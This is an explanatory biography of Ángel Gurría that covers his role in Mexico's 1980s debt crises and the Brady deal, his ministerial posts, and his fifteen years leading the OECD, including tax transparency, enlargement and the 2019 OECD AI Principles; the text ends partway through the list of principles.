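# Angel Gurría: from Mexican finance minister to OECD Secretary-General

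## What did Gurría do in Mexican government before he led the OECD?

José Ángel Gurría Treviño, usually called Ángel Gurría, is a Mexican economist born in Tampico on 8 May 1950. He negotiated Mexico's foreign debt through the 1980s and served as foreign minister and then finance minister between 1994 and 2000. He was Secretary-General of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) from June 2006 to May 2021.

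The OECD is a Paris-based body of 38 mostly rich democracies. It compares their policies, publishes economic statistics and helps governments agree on common standards. Those governments choose the Secretary-General, who runs the staff, proposes work and chairs the Council, the governing body where each member has a seat. The Secretary-General cannot bind a member to anything. Even the standards the Council adopts as Recommendations have no legal force and depend on governments keeping their word. The job is mostly persuasion, and Gurría had spent much of his earlier career persuading people, mostly bankers, who did not have to agree with him.

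Gurría studied economics at the National Autonomous University of Mexico (UNAM) and took a master's in development economics at the University of Leeds in 1974, according to *Influential Leaders*, a list of notable business-school graduates published by the association AACSB. Some biographies add postgraduate study at Harvard. The OECD's official biography lists the UNAM and Leeds degrees but doesn't mention Harvard, so any study there probably didn't lead to a degree.

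Gurría started work in public finance in 1968, the year he turned eighteen. Over the next eight years he held junior posts at the state electricity company, the development bank Nacional Financiera (Nafin), a rural development fund and the office of the mayor of Mexico City. From 1976 to 1978 he was in London as Mexico's representative to the International Coffee Organization, where producing and consuming countries negotiated over the coffee trade. He then worked on foreign debt at the Finance Ministry until 1992. After that he headed the foreign trade bank, Bancomext, and then Nafin. Critics later criticized him for the pension that came with the Nafin job.

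### The debt negotiator

Mexico's public sector owed foreigners $4 billion in 1973 and $43 billion in 1981, according to *The Mexican Crisis*, a chapter of the official history of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries that run short of foreign currency. Borrowing against future oil revenue had looked sensible while oil prices were high, but in 1981 they began to fall and American interest rates rose. Banks grew nervous and lent for shorter periods, which left a large amount of debt due in August 1982.

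On 11 August Gurría told the finance minister, Jesús Silva Herzog, that the banks were refusing to make new loans to cover the principal due the following Monday. The central bank did not have the reserves to pay. Two days later Gurría and Silva Herzog were in Washington, looking for money.

More than 500 banks had substantial loans to the Mexican government. A default would hurt them all, so as a group they did best by leaving their money in, but each bank did best by getting out before the others. On 20 August Silva Herzog asked representatives of 115 banks in New York to postpone principal payments for 90 days while Mexico kept paying interest, and 14 of the largest lenders formed a committee to negotiate on behalf of the rest. Creditors went on to use the same approach across Latin America. William Rhodes of Citibank became the committee's driving force and negotiated with Gurría for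 years. Emergency credit from the United States and other countries' central banks covered the shortfall until December, when the IMF approved a loan of about $3.75 billion over three years and the banks agreed to lend another $5 billion.

In June 1983 Gurría headed the Mexican delegation that met 15 creditor governments at the OECD's headquarters in Paris to reschedule debts. They agreed to spread repayment of about $1.2 billion of officially guaranteed private debts over six years. The IMF's *Containing the Crisis, 1983–85* describes his part in a much bigger deal with banks in 1984. The banks were willing to reschedule several years of repayments at once, but they wanted the IMF to keep monitoring Mexico after its loan programme ended. Gurría would not accept a contract with the banks that required extra IMF surveillance. He proposed that the IMF use its ordinary annual review, with technical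 visits in between if necessary, and that the banks receive reports confined to Mexico's creditworthiness. The final scheme was close to this. Mexico would write its own yearly programme, and the IMF would review it twice a year without negotiating it. In September 1984 Mexico and the banks agreed in principle to reschedule nearly $50 billion, the largest such deal up to then, and to extend the repayment period from 8 years to 14.

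A year later, two earthquakes wrecked parts of Mexico City when Mexico had about $1 billion of principal coming due to banks. According to the IMF historian, Gurría feared that a crowd would lynch him and his colleagues if they even proposed paying it. He got the banks to roll it over.

After the oil price fell again, Mexico and its creditors returned to negotiations in 1986. Urzúa (2000), in *Medio siglo de relaciones entre el Banco Mundial y México*, a history of Mexico's dealings with the World Bank, puts that year's package at about $52 billion. Mexico now had twenty years to repay nearly $44 billion of old loans. The interest rate on them fell to 0.8125 percentage points above LIBOR, the rate at which London banks lent to one another, and the banks lent Mexico another $6 billion. Time magazine reported that year that the lower margin would save Mexico $300 million a year.

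Four years of rescheduling had postponed Mexico's payments, but the present value of its debt had hardly changed because the postponed payments carried interest. The IMF's *Debt Denouement, 1987–89* makes the same point about the whole debt strategy of those years. Mexico needed the banks to accept less than they were owed.

Gurría can claim credit for helping to arrange the debt swap Mexico announced in December 1987, though not for the idea. The World Bank had commissioned the finance professor Donald Lessard to work out how financial engineering might reduce Mexico's debt. It kept the papers secret for fear of a leak, but Mexican officials saw them in confidence. Under the heading "Gurría appropriates an idea", Urzúa recounts that World Bank staff later learned Gurría had gone to New York to find a firm willing to try it. He found J.P. Morgan, and Mexico offered to swap up to $20 billion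 of old loans for a smaller amount of new bonds, with the discount set by auction. To make the bonds attractive, Mexico would buy US Treasury bonds to guarantee the principal, but not the interest.

Mexico hoped for a discount of about 50 per cent. Fewer than 100 banks took part, and they exchanged $3.67 billion of loans for $2.56 billion of bonds, a discount of 30 per cent. Urzúa calls the operation a failure. The IMF historian calls it a watershed, because it proved that a market for such bonds existed and contained much of what the US Treasury would propose a year later. They can both be right, since the exchange took only about $1.1 billion off a debt many times larger but was useful as a trial run. A second attempt could fix its weak points, which were the lack of a guarantee on interest and the annoyance of big creditors such as Citibank at a deal made outside the committee.

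### The Brady deal

The second attempt came on 10 March 1989, when the US Treasury Secretary, Nicholas Brady, announced that Washington would support debt reduction. Banks would exchange their loans for bonds that were worth less or paid less interest, backed by IMF and World Bank money. Large losses on Latin American loans might have bankrupted some banks in 1982. By 1989 the major banks could afford such losses because they had set aside provisions and strengthened their capital, as *Debt Relief by Private Creditors* (2021) explains.

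Mexico was the first country to reach a deal, on 23 July 1989. Each bank could choose among three options, whose terms Urzúa sets out:

- exchange its loans for 30-year bonds with a face value 35 per cent lower, paying 0.8125 points over LIBOR;
- exchange them for 30-year bonds at full face value, paying a fixed 6.25 per cent;
- keep its loans as they were and lend Mexico a further 25 per cent of their value over four years.

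The table shows the annual interest for a bank that held $100 of Mexican debt at the 1986 margin of 0.8125 points over LIBOR. It uses Urzúa's figures for average LIBOR, which are 9.1 per cent in 1990 and 3.9 per cent in 1994. The last row assumes that the bank has paid out all its new lending, at the same margin.

| The bank's choice | Mexico owes | Yearly interest at the 1990 rate | Yearly interest at the 1994 rate |
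|---|---|---|---|
| Old loan, no deal | $100 | $9.91 | $4.71 |
| Cut in principal | $65 | $6.44 | $3.06 |
| Lower fixed rate | $100 | $6.25 | $6.25 |
| New loans | $125 | $12.39 | $5.89 |

At 1990 interest rates, both the fixed-rate bond and the bond with reduced principal cut Mexico's interest bill by more than a third. By 1994 the fixed-rate bond was costing Mexico more than the old loan would have. Nobody could have known that in 1989, and the fixed rate protected the country against another rise in interest rates like the one that helped cause its 1982 crisis. The banks put 46.5 per cent of the $48.2 billion of eligible debt into the fixed-rate bond, 42.6 per cent into the bond with reduced principal, and the remaining tenth or so into new loans.

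Those shares also help explain why critics thought the relief was small. A 35 per cent cut on 42.6 per cent of the debt comes to about $7.2 billion. The guarantees behind the new bonds came to $7.1 billion, and Mexico borrowed much of that from the World Bank, the IMF and Japan. Mexico gained far more from lower interest payments, roughly $1.5 billion a year at 1990 rates, than from the reduction in its debt. In July 1989, the Los Angeles Times opinion piece *Mexico Counts on Image, Not Reality, of Debt Rescue* dismissed the agreement as a stopgap that would last two or three years. Another critic, in the Los Angeles Times (1990), estimated the saving at about $2 billion a year and objected that total external debt would still rise.

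Mexico's economy recovered somewhat, and World Bank publications gave the Brady deal most of the credit. Urzúa reasonably doubts this, because world interest rates fell steeply, privatisation brought in more than 4 per cent of national output in both 1991 and 1992, and foreign investors were arriving in expectation of a North American trade agreement. He cites an OECD-sponsored study that found a moderate benefit for Mexico and a large one for Costa Rica.

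Gurría shared responsibility for the deal with several others. The minister in charge was Pedro Aspe, an economist trained at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who took over the Finance Ministry in December 1988. He led the delegation that warned the US Treasury in February 1989 that Mexico would ask for a large reduction, and he opened the talks with the banks that spring. When the talks stalled on 20 July, President Carlos Salinas ordered the negotiators home. This alarmed the Treasury, which called both sides back for a last round that Brady oversaw himself. World Bank staff helped to value the options and at first favoured a tougher line towards the banks than Mexico eventually took. Brady's deputy, David Mulford, conceived the plan. According to Gurría's own account of the negotiations, Mulford let slip a curse against the "numbers people" on the Mexican side during the last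 round.

The familiar description of Gurría as the man who negotiated Mexico's debt is accurate for the reschedulings, where independent histories name him repeatedly. For the Brady deal, Aspe shares the credit and probably deserves more of it. Unlike Aspe, Gurría had been involved in the negotiations since August 1982, and he had already tried to persuade the banks to accept a discount.

### Foreign minister, 1994 to 1998

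Aspe lost his good reputation in 1994. The IMF's *Tequila Hangover* opens that autumn with the Dutch central banker Wim Duisenberg introducing him to an audience of financiers as the "personification of stability". Ernesto Zedillo became president on 1 December and made Gurría foreign minister. The peso collapsed less than three months after Duisenberg's introduction. By Christmas the government had devalued the peso and then let it float, and was running out of dollars to repay its short-term debt.

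The Finance Ministry, which Guillermo Ortiz had taken over at the end of December 1994, was responsible for the loans that followed, up to $20 billion from the United States and nearly $18 billion from the IMF in early 1995. Biographies of Gurría credit him with requesting this aid. As a foreign minister who had spent a decade dealing with American bankers and Treasury officials, he was clearly useful in Washington, but calling him the rescue's negotiator would overstate his role.

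The claim that he negotiated the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) as foreign minister is also exaggerated. The three governments signed NAFTA in December 1992, and it took effect on 1 January 1994, eleven months before he took the post. Mexico's chief negotiator was Herminio Blanco, of the trade ministry. Gurría worked at the Finance Ministry and then Bancomext in those years and may well have contributed. During his term as foreign minister, Mexico signed a trade agreement with the European Union in December 1997.

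Gurría's best-known dispute with Washington was over the Helms-Burton Act of March 1996, which allowed Americans to sue foreign companies that used property confiscated by the Cuban government and barred those companies' executives from the United States. Like Canada and the European Union, he argued that one country should not punish another's companies for lawful trade with a third. In October 1996 Mexico passed a law forbidding its companies to comply with the Act. Mexico had maintained relations with Cuba since the Cuban revolution, so he was following national policy.

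The conflict in Chiapas was harder to defend abroad. On 1 January 1994, the day NAFTA began, the Zapatista Army of National Liberation seized four county seats in that poor southern state, demanding land, work, health care and democracy. The government declared a ceasefire after twelve days of fighting. According to SIPAZ, a peace organisation working in Chiapas, the fighting killed 145 people by the government's count and as many as 1,000 by the rebels'. The Zapatistas then spread their message by fax and internet, and foreign sympathisers took up their cause. In the English version given in Rehla's *Zapatista 94*, Gurría replied that no shot had been fired in Chiapas for fifteen months, and that since the first ten days it had been "a war of ink, of the written word, a war on the Internet".

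Counting fifteen months from the ceasefire dates the remark to April 1995. It was a shrewd observation about the rebels' methods. *The Zapatista "Social Netwar" in Mexico* (Ronfeldt, Arquilla and colleagues, 1998) similarly describes a violent insurgency that became a nonviolent but "no less disruptive" campaign. But the remark left out a good deal about conditions in Chiapas. Two months earlier, in February 1995, Zedillo had sent the army to capture the rebel spokesman, Subcomandante Marcos. The Independent reported that sympathisers responded by circulating an alert with the president's direct fax number, and that his machine either burnt out or had to be switched off. In December 1997, in Gurría's last weeks as foreign minister, paramilitaries killed 45 people in the Chiapas village of Acteal.

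### Finance minister, 1998 to 2000

Gurría moved to the Finance Ministry in January 1998, when Ortiz left to run the central bank. Oil supplied about a third of government revenue at the time, and the average price of Mexico's export crude fell from over $16 a barrel in 1997 to about $10 in 1998. The government cut its budget three times that year, in January, March and July. The painful part of the recovery from the 1994 crash had happened under Ortiz, so Gurría maintained Mexico's stabilisation more than he designed it, although admirers have since called him its architect. Keeping the budget under control through 1998 was still an achievement in its own right, though an unpopular one.

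He also inherited the bank rescue. After the crash, borrowers had stopped paying and Mexico's banks were close to failing. Fobaproa, a deposit-protection fund, took over their bad loans and gave them government-backed notes in return. By early 1998 those liabilities came to about 552 billion pesos, which was about $65 billion or roughly a seventh of Mexico's annual output. In March Zedillo asked Congress to turn the whole amount into public debt, and Gurría had to defend the request.

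The government argued that without the rescue, ordinary people would have lost their savings. Opponents answered that the notes had committed taxpayers without the approval of Congress, and that the bad loans included debts of rich businessmen who could have paid and loans that bankers had made to themselves and their friends. The left-wing Party of the Democratic Revolution, then led by Andrés Manuel López Obrador, made the rescue a national scandal. In December 1998 the governing PRI and the conservative National Action Party passed a compromise under which a new agency, IPAB, took over the liabilities. The budget would pay interest on them each year without their formally becoming public debt, a distinction that made little difference to taxpayers. Gurría had not designed the rescue or approved the loans, most of which dated from before his time, so the fair complaint is only that he worked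 to get the losses paid for before anyone had established who was responsible for them.

In 1999 Gurría chaired the OECD's annual meeting of ministers, five years after Mexico had joined. By then his main concern at home was the presidential election of July 2000. In June 1999 he announced credit lines and loans worth $23.7 billion, including a little over $4 billion from the IMF, to protect the peso from a run. The opposition candidate, Vicente Fox, won the election, ending the PRI's seven decades in the presidency, and the peso remained stable. Fox later nominated Gurría to lead the OECD.

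The OECD biography bases his reputation as finance minister on this handover, when Mexico changed governments without a financial crisis "for the first time in a generation". The dates support that claim. Mexico turned to the IMF after an exchange crisis in the election year of 1976, and Gurría made his name during the default scare of 1982. The 1988 handover from Miguel de la Madrid to Salinas passed without a crash, but the central bank was losing reserves so fast that it would soon have been unable to pay interest on the foreign debt. The peso collapsed in 1994, three weeks after Zedillo's inauguration.

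The same policy choices caused each of these crises. The government held the peso at or near a set rate while prices rose faster at home than abroad, so the peso became too expensive. The remedy was to devalue or cut spending, and no outgoing president wanted to do either before an election. José López Portillo, president until December 1982, said that a president who devalues the currency devalues himself. Reserves fell in the meantime, and the adjustment came all at once around the change of government.

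By 2000 the peso had been floating for more than five years, so the government had no exchange rate that it could suddenly fail to defend. Gurría had no part in the decision to float, which the government took under duress in December 1994. He was also fortunate that the economy of the United States, which bought nearly nine-tenths of Mexico's exports, grew by about 4 per cent in 2000, and that Mexican crude was selling for more than twice its 1998 price.

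Gurría can fairly claim the budget discipline and the credit lines as achievements. The credit lines are hard to judge, because they would have gone unused whether they prevented a crisis or were never needed. In August 2000, a month after the election, Mexico announced that it would repay the IMF ahead of schedule, which suggests that the danger was modest by then. The floating exchange rate probably did more than any minister to keep the handover calm. When the US economy slowed in 2001, Mexico fell into recession too, but the peso held. Francisco Gil Díaz had by then succeeded Gurría as finance minister.

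## What did Gurría do with three terms at the OECD?

Donald Johnston, the Canadian who had led the OECD since 1996, was due to step down in May 2006. Six governments put forward candidates to replace him, and the OECD (2005) announced the names in July 2005. President Fox nominated Gurría. His rivals were three other former finance ministers, Marek Belka of Poland, Alain Madelin of France and Han Seung-soo of Korea, and two academics, Allan Fels of Australia and Sawako Takeuchi of Japan.

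The members' ambassadors narrowed the field by sounding out each government. The first round, in October, left Belka, Gurría and Takeuchi, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Selection of Next Secretary-General of the OECD* (2005). In the second, each government named two candidates in order of preference, and Takeuchi dropped out. Gurría lobbied in person throughout and had about 150 interviews in the member countries. A leaked cable, the US Embassy in Wellington's *NZ's position on OECD Sec Gen selection* (2005), shows that the United States preferred him to Belka and that New Zealand agreed. On 25 November he beat Belka in a secret ballot with the support of a "clear majority" of the 30 members, according to Central Banking's *OECD names Mexican as secretary-general*. He was the first person from an emerging economy to win the post.

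During the campaign, Gurría said he wanted the OECD to be the "secretariat of globalization", according to The Himalayan Times' *Gurria to lead OECD* (2005). By the following May, he described a humbler goal, telling an interviewer in Business Recorder's *Liberal Mexican economist takes over at OECD* (2006) that the OECD aimed "to share experiences and not give advice". His work in office was closer to the first ambition.

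OECD members gave Gurría a second term in late 2010, to run until 1 June 2016. All 34 members backed a third on 26 May 2015, according to DW's *Gurria re-elected OECD chief* (2015). That term ran from June 2016 to 31 May 2021. Unanimity is weaker evidence of enthusiasm than it sounds, because OECD members settle nearly everything by consensus, but any large member unhappy with him could have obstructed his reappointment, and none did. In July 2020 he announced that he would not seek a fourth term.

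### Enlargement

Gurría inherited a deadlock over new members. According to the Irish Times' *Mexican aspirant for top post sets out stall*, an interview from the 2005 campaign, the European Union had just admitted ten countries and its governments wanted all of them in the OECD. The United States and other non-European members did not want many small European states to shift the balance. Every member had a veto, so no country was admitted. Gurría suggested letting one country speak and vote for several others, roughly as countries do at the IMF.

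Before taking office, Gurría insisted that the OECD settle how it made decisions before admitting new members. Otherwise, he argued in VOA's *New OECD Head Says Expansion Not Top Priority*, the members could not tell a newcomer how much say it would have or what membership would cost. In May 2006 the members agreed to majority voting on a limited range of matters, but admitting a country still required unanimity.

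That December he tried to break the deadlock with a paper of his own. The US Embassy in Paris' *Council Discusses Budget, May Ministerial As Well As Enlargement and Enhanced Engagement* (2006), a cable to Washington, records his proposals and the ambassadors' reactions. He wanted the early entrants to include several big emerging economies, starting with Russia and Brazil. China and India might follow before long. He was keen on Chile, thought Israel possible, and named Slovenia as the EU state that might go first. He also suggested discussing how the EU was represented on the Council.

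Most of the EU ambassadors objected and demanded that Gurría delete the sentence about their representation. The Greek ambassador questioned naming any EU candidate. Belgium warned that China, Russia and India would change the nature of the organisation. Korea, New Zealand and Mexico preferred to concentrate on the large economies. Gurría answered that membership would ultimately be a political decision and asked the ambassadors to consult their capitals.

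The ministers compromised on 16 May 2007. They opened membership talks with Chile, Estonia, Israel, Russia and Slovenia, and told Gurría to build closer ties with Brazil, China, India, Indonesia and South Africa "with a view to possible membership", in the words of the OECD (2007) resolution. Each side got some of the candidates it wanted, and Gurría got talks with Russia but not with Brazil.

Accession is the only time when the OECD has real leverage over a government's laws. Its committees compare the candidate's policies with OECD standards and members' practice, and the candidate usually has to change something before they approve. Chile worked with the OECD for a year on banking reforms and tax evasion before it joined, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chile, Estonia, Israel, Slovenia Join OECD* (2010). Colombia's talks took much longer, partly because the labour committee withheld its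 approval over concerns about workers' rights and violence against trade unionists. The joining dates below come from the OECD's list of ratifications.

| Country | Talks opened | Joined |
|---|---|---|
| Chile | May 2007 | 7 May 2010 |
| Slovenia | May 2007 | 21 July 2010 |
| Israel | May 2007 | 7 September 2010 |
| Estonia | May 2007 | 9 December 2010 |
| Latvia | May 2013 | 1 July 2016 |
| Lithuania | April 2015 | 5 July 2018 |
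| Colombia | May 2013 | 28 April 2020 |
| Costa Rica | April 2015 | 25 May 2021 |

Costa Rica joined six days before his last term ended. Growing from 30 members to 38 after years of paralysis is a solid achievement, and the 2006 cable shows that he took the initiative. But it isn't the enlargement he had asked for. The eight new members together have around 90 million people, fewer than half as many as Brazil. The members suspended membership talks with Russia in March 2014, after it annexed Crimea, and ended them in 2022.

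None of the five large partners joined in his time either. They took part in committees, adopted some OECD standards and supplied data for its comparisons. Clifton and Díaz-Fuentes, two economists who have studied the OECD's efforts to adapt to China, found only limited progress in bringing China closer to the organisation. Gurría could include China in discussions but not make it want to join an organisation whose rules other countries had written.

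### The G20 and G7

Gurría took the OECD's work to large economies that would not join it. Terra Daily's *OECD Still Relevant Incoming Head Says* reported that in early 2006 he was already describing the OECD as a possible permanent think tank for the G8, the club of rich democracies plus Russia. In 2007 the G8 leaders asked the OECD to host their dialogue with five emerging economies. The financial crisis then moved the important discussions to the G20, which includes China, India and Brazil and has no permanent staff.

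President Obama invited Gurría to the G20 summit of September 2009 and asked him to appoint a "sherpa", an official who prepares the meetings on a leader's behalf. The OECD's *Pittsburgh, United States 2009* dates the organisation's formal role in the G20 from that invitation. The Secretary-General has since attended the leaders' summits and the meetings of finance ministers, while OECD staff write background reports and check whether governments have kept their promises. Gurría attended G7 summits as a guest of the host country.

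Official biographies, such as Swiss Re's *Ángel Gurría*, say that he "firmly established" the OECD as a pillar of global economic governance. The OECD undoubtedly had access to the G20, but the effect of that access is harder to measure. Kirton (2025), in *The OECD's Contribution to G20 Summit Implementation, 2008–2023*, examined 436 G20 commitments that researchers had scored for compliance. Only 11 mentioned the OECD, and governments carried those out at an average rate of 76 per cent, but 11 is too few to show whether the OECD made a difference. Its G20 role mattered most in taxation, where G20 leaders assigned work to OECD staff and threatened countries that refused to cooperate.

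### Tax

Until 2009, bank secrecy laws in places such as Switzerland often prevented tax offices from learning anything about residents they suspected of hiding money abroad. At a UN conference on development finance in November 2008, Gurría urged a crackdown on tax evasion. The following April, G20 leaders whose governments were short of revenue threatened sanctions against tax havens, and the OECD published a list of jurisdictions sorted by their willingness to cooperate. Within a week, the four in the worst category, including Costa Rica, had promised to comply.

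The first standard required countries to share information on request, but a tax office had to know whom to ask about. A body called the Global Forum reviewed whether countries complied, and in its first few years it grew to 118 members and completed almost 100 reviews. Under the automatic system the OECD published in 2014, banks report the accounts of foreign residents to their own tax authority every year, and the authority passes the details to the account holders' home countries. The legal basis was an older convention that the OECD and the Council of Europe opened to all countries in 2010. By 2019 governments were exchanging data on about 84 million accounts holding some €10 trillion.

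The OECD's common system for reporting bank accounts held by foreigners is probably the most consequential change of Gurría's fifteen years, though he shares the credit with many others. In 2010 the United States passed a law requiring foreign banks to report on their American customers. Banks and governments were preparing for it before it took effect in 2014, which made a common system easier to accept. OECD tax officials wrote the rules. Gurría kept the subject in front of ministers and, having been a finance minister himself, had the standing to press finance ministers. The United States never adopted the OECD's system, so it receives more information than it gives.

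Companies were a harder problem than individuals because much of what they did was legal. A multinational can place a patent or a brand in a low-tax country and have its subsidiaries elsewhere pay to use it. The payments move taxable profit to that country from the places where the company has its customers and factories. The OECD called this base erosion and profit shifting (BEPS) and estimated that it cost governments $100–240 billion a year, or 4 to 10 per cent of their corporate tax revenue. With G20 backing, it drew up a 15-action plan in 2013 and finished the rules in 2015. Large groups now have to tell tax authorities the profit they earn and the tax they pay in each country, and treaties contain stronger protection against companies that route income through a country only for its tax benefits.

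The 2015 rules left open how to tax a digital company that has millions of users in a country but hardly any offices or staff there. France introduced its own tax on digital revenue in 2019, and the United States threatened tariffs in response. Gurría warned that failure to agree would lead to a trade war. His staff proposed letting the countries where customers live tax a share of the largest companies' profits, and setting a minimum tax rate everywhere. The talks missed their deadline at the end of 2020, chiefly because the United States had backed away from the first proposal.

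The minimum tax applies to groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million. Suppose a German group has a subsidiary that earns €100 million in a country where it pays €5 million in tax, a rate of 5 per cent. The rules exempt a return on real activity, which will eventually be 5 per cent of the subsidiary's payroll and physical assets. If those come to €60 million, the exempt amount is €3 million. Germany then charges the missing 10 percentage points on the other €97 million and collects €9.7 million. The low-tax country may charge the same amount first, and has good reason to, because otherwise Germany collects it. Either way, the group gains much less by booking its profits there.

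The OECD wrote most of the design of this deal under Gurría, but governments agreed on the rate and the deal itself after he left. The Biden administration revived the talks in spring 2021, the G7 finance ministers accepted a rate of at least 15 per cent on 5 June, five days after he left office, and 136 countries and territories signed up in October.

The agreement has since lost much of its reach. IGCC's *Why a Populist Trump Administration Struck a Side Deal with the OECD* describes how the G7 agreed in June 2025 to let the American tax system operate "side by side" with the global one, after Republicans in Congress threatened retaliatory taxes. If the group in the example were American, the low-tax country could still charge its own top-up, but Germany and other countries could not. The United States would tax the profits under its own rules, which have a lower rate and let companies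 average their taxes across high-tax and low-tax countries. The exemption became part of the global deal in January 2026, the Associated Press reported on Fortune's *OECD* page. The minimum tax is in force in many countries, including most of the EU. The plan to share out the profits of the largest companies still has no treaty in force.

Poorer countries object more to who wrote these rules than to their aims. OECD and G20 members designed the BEPS package. Other governments could join the work on an equal footing from 2016, but only if they accepted the standards already agreed. More than 135 countries and territories had joined by the time Gurría left. He could also point to Tax Inspectors Without Borders, which he co-chaired with the UN Development Programme and which sends experienced auditors to help tax offices in developing countries. But the footing was less equal in practice, because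 a small finance ministry can't staff dozens of technical meetings in Paris. Kenya, Nigeria, Pakistan and Sri Lanka stayed out of the 2021 deal.

In 2023 developing countries used their majority at the UN General Assembly, where each state has one vote, to start work on a rival tax convention. The United States walked out of the talks in 2025. Chile, the first country to join the OECD under Gurría, withdrew in September 2026. In Cooperativa's *Decano UAndes criticó retiro de Chile de mesa ONU sobre cooperación tributaria* (2026), the Chilean academic Álvaro García Marín called Chile's withdrawal a political decision that was hard to understand and had no economic effect.

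### Growth and inequality

In May 2007 the OECD's central forecast for the world economy was benign. The worst financial crisis since the 1930s followed within eighteen months, and Gurría concluded that the organisation's models and habits of thought were too narrow. In 2012 he launched New Approaches to Economic Challenges, a programme that invited critics of mainstream economics to Paris and encouraged staff to study how finance, inequality and the environment affect one another. The programme was useful as a forum for argument, but its effect on the forecasts and country surveys that make up much of the OECD's regular work is harder to find.

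The OECD introduced the Better Life Index in 2011 to compare countries on eleven subjects, including housing, health, safety and life satisfaction. Visitors to the website rank the countries by choosing how much each subject matters to them, and there is no official ranking. This avoids an argument about whether clean air is worth more than income, but it also leaves finance ministers with no single score to respond to, and gross domestic product still features prominently in the news.

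Gurría argued for "inclusive growth" on the grounds that inequality damages growth itself. In 2014 the OECD published an estimate that rising inequality had taken 4.7 percentage points off the average member's cumulative growth between 1990 and 2010. This gave finance ministries a reason to care about inequality, but the estimate is rough because it comes from comparing about thirty countries that differ in many other ways. The OECD's language did shift, from recommending more flexible labour markets in the 1990s to publishing regularly on top incomes and the squeezed middle class. According to Investment Executive, Gurría's stated aims for his third term included putting people's well-being at the centre of the OECD's work on growth.

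### Climate

Gurría called for a "big fat price on carbon" so often that the phrase became his trademark. Standard economics holds that if emitting carbon dioxide costs money, through a tax or a permit, companies and households will find the cheapest ways to emit less. In a London lecture in October 2013, he went further and said that governments had to cut net emissions from fossil fuels to zero in the second half of the century. The Paris Agreement adopted a similar goal two years later.

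OECD members were slow to price carbon. An OECD study of 41 countries, using data for 2012, found that 60 per cent of their carbon emissions from energy were unpriced and that 90 per cent were priced below €30 a tonne or not at all. The OECD considered €30 a low estimate of the damage from each tonne. Critics take such gaps as proof that the organisation's advice has little effect. Gurría argued that a body without legal powers applies pressure by publishing them. That is a fair description of the job, but judged by these figures, the pressure had not achieved much.

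Gurría achieved more on coal. In 2015 he urged governments to reconsider new coal-fired power stations, and that November the OECD countries that coordinate export credits agreed to restrict public finance for the dirtiest plants abroad. Japan, Korea and Australia had resisted tighter limits. The group did not ban such support for coal plants that do not capture their emissions until October 2021, after he had left.

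His part in the Paris Agreement was more contentious. Rich countries had promised to provide $100 billion a year in climate finance by 2020, and shortly before the 2015 conference the OECD reported that they had reached $62 billion in 2014. India's finance ministry disputed the method and said the only firm figure was $2.2 billion. The OECD had counted loans at face value, along with private money that public funds had attracted. The total was defensible under the OECD's definitions, but poorer countries had reason to ask why the donors' own organisation was counting the money.

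### The charge of mission drift

By the end of Gurría's tenure, the OECD was advising governments on teenage drinking, obesity, gender, water, trust in government and, from 2019, principles for artificial intelligence. Conservatives in Washington thought this was too much. The Heritage Foundation complained in *New Secretary-General Could Stop Organization for Economic Cooperation and Development From Veering*, published when he left in 2021, that the organisation had "clearly deviated from its initial mission".

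Ruhl and Yared (2026), both economists and former delegates to the OECD, make a more careful case in *Hay que recuperar la OCDE, no abandonarla*. They want the United States to reform the organisation rather than leave it. They date its drift to 2013, when the OECD's Economic Policy Committee widened its mandate from economic surveillance and growth to include social and environmental consequences. Programmes on gender budgeting, environmental justice, social mobility and alternatives to gross domestic product followed. They warn against turning the OECD into a "mini-United Nations" and want it to focus on economic competition with China, in areas such as critical minerals and semiconductors.

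The date falls in the middle of Gurría's second term, and he favoured the change. He had campaigned in 2005 on water, migration and poverty, and the members chose him anyway. But the OECD worked on a wide range of subjects long before he arrived. It has worked on the environment since about 1970 and has compared schoolchildren's test results since 2000. One of Ruhl and Yared's own examples of the OECD at its best is a 1981 agreement among members to accept one another's chemical safety tests, which has little to do with economic surveillance. Their programme for competing with China would replace one set of additional subjects with another, so it would not make the organisation much narrower.

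Member governments also funded the OECD's broad agenda. Besides paying compulsory dues, they make voluntary contributions to projects they like, so work on a subject can grow because a few of them want it, even if it is not a priority for the rest. Narrowing the agenda would have meant turning that money down, which Gurría was not inclined to do.

It is hard to tell whether all this work was worth doing. The OECD's *Secretariat response to the final report of the independent external evaluation*, written after Gurría's time, defended work that crosses policy areas on the ground that today's problems do too, but conceded that it is "difficult to isolate the impact of OECD work". That makes it hard either to prove that the newer programmes were a waste or to persuade a sceptical government to keep paying for them. The United States provides about 18 per cent of the core budget, and the Cato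 Institute's *Could America leave OECD* suggests that President Trump might use the threat of leaving to force changes.

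## What did Gurría say and do about artificial intelligence?

Artificial intelligence (AI) was a late addition to the OECD's agenda, but the organisation moved quickly on it. Japan raised the subject in 2016, during its G7 presidency, and the OECD organised its first forum on AI that year. In 2017 the G7 asked the OECD to encourage a wider discussion of a "human centric approach" to AI, according to the OECD's *Artificial intelligence*. That October, officials, companies and researchers met in Paris for a two-day conference. In May 2019, governments adopted the OECD AI Principles, the first intergovernmental standard on AI.

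### Who wrote the principles

According to the background notes to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the committee of government officials that handles digital policy agreed in May 2018 to form an expert group, with the aim of drafting a Recommendation in 2019. More than 50 people joined. Wonki Min, a vice-minister in Korea's science ministry, chaired both the group and the committee. The OECD's list of the group's members includes officials from more than 20 countries, including Russia and Singapore, along with trade unionists, privacy campaigners and employees of Microsoft, IBM, DeepMind and OpenAI. Javier Juárez Mojica, a Mexican telecoms regulator, helped lead the subgroup that worked on what counts as AI.

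The experts met four times and agreed on their proposals in Dubai in February 2019. The committee turned these into a draft, consulted other parts of the OECD and approved the text in Paris on 15 March. One of the experts was Pam Dixon, who runs the World Privacy Forum, a research group. In *OECD draft Council Recommendation of AI is now final*, Dixon (2019) credited Min and two OECD officials, Andrew Wyckoff and Anne Carblanc, with leading the work. Dixon also thanked "the OECD Secretary", possibly meaning Gurría, but only for the invitation to take part.

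Ministers adopted the Recommendation on 22 May 2019. Forty-two countries signed up: all 36 OECD members at the time, plus Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania. American support was important because OECD standards need consensus. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's deputy assistant for technology policy, called the Recommendation "a historic step", according to the technology-industry blog Project DISCO.

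The five principles apply to everyone who builds or runs AI systems:

- AI should benefit people and the planet, including through inclusive growth.
- It should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy.
- People should know when they are dealing with an AI system, and those it harms should be able to challenge the result.
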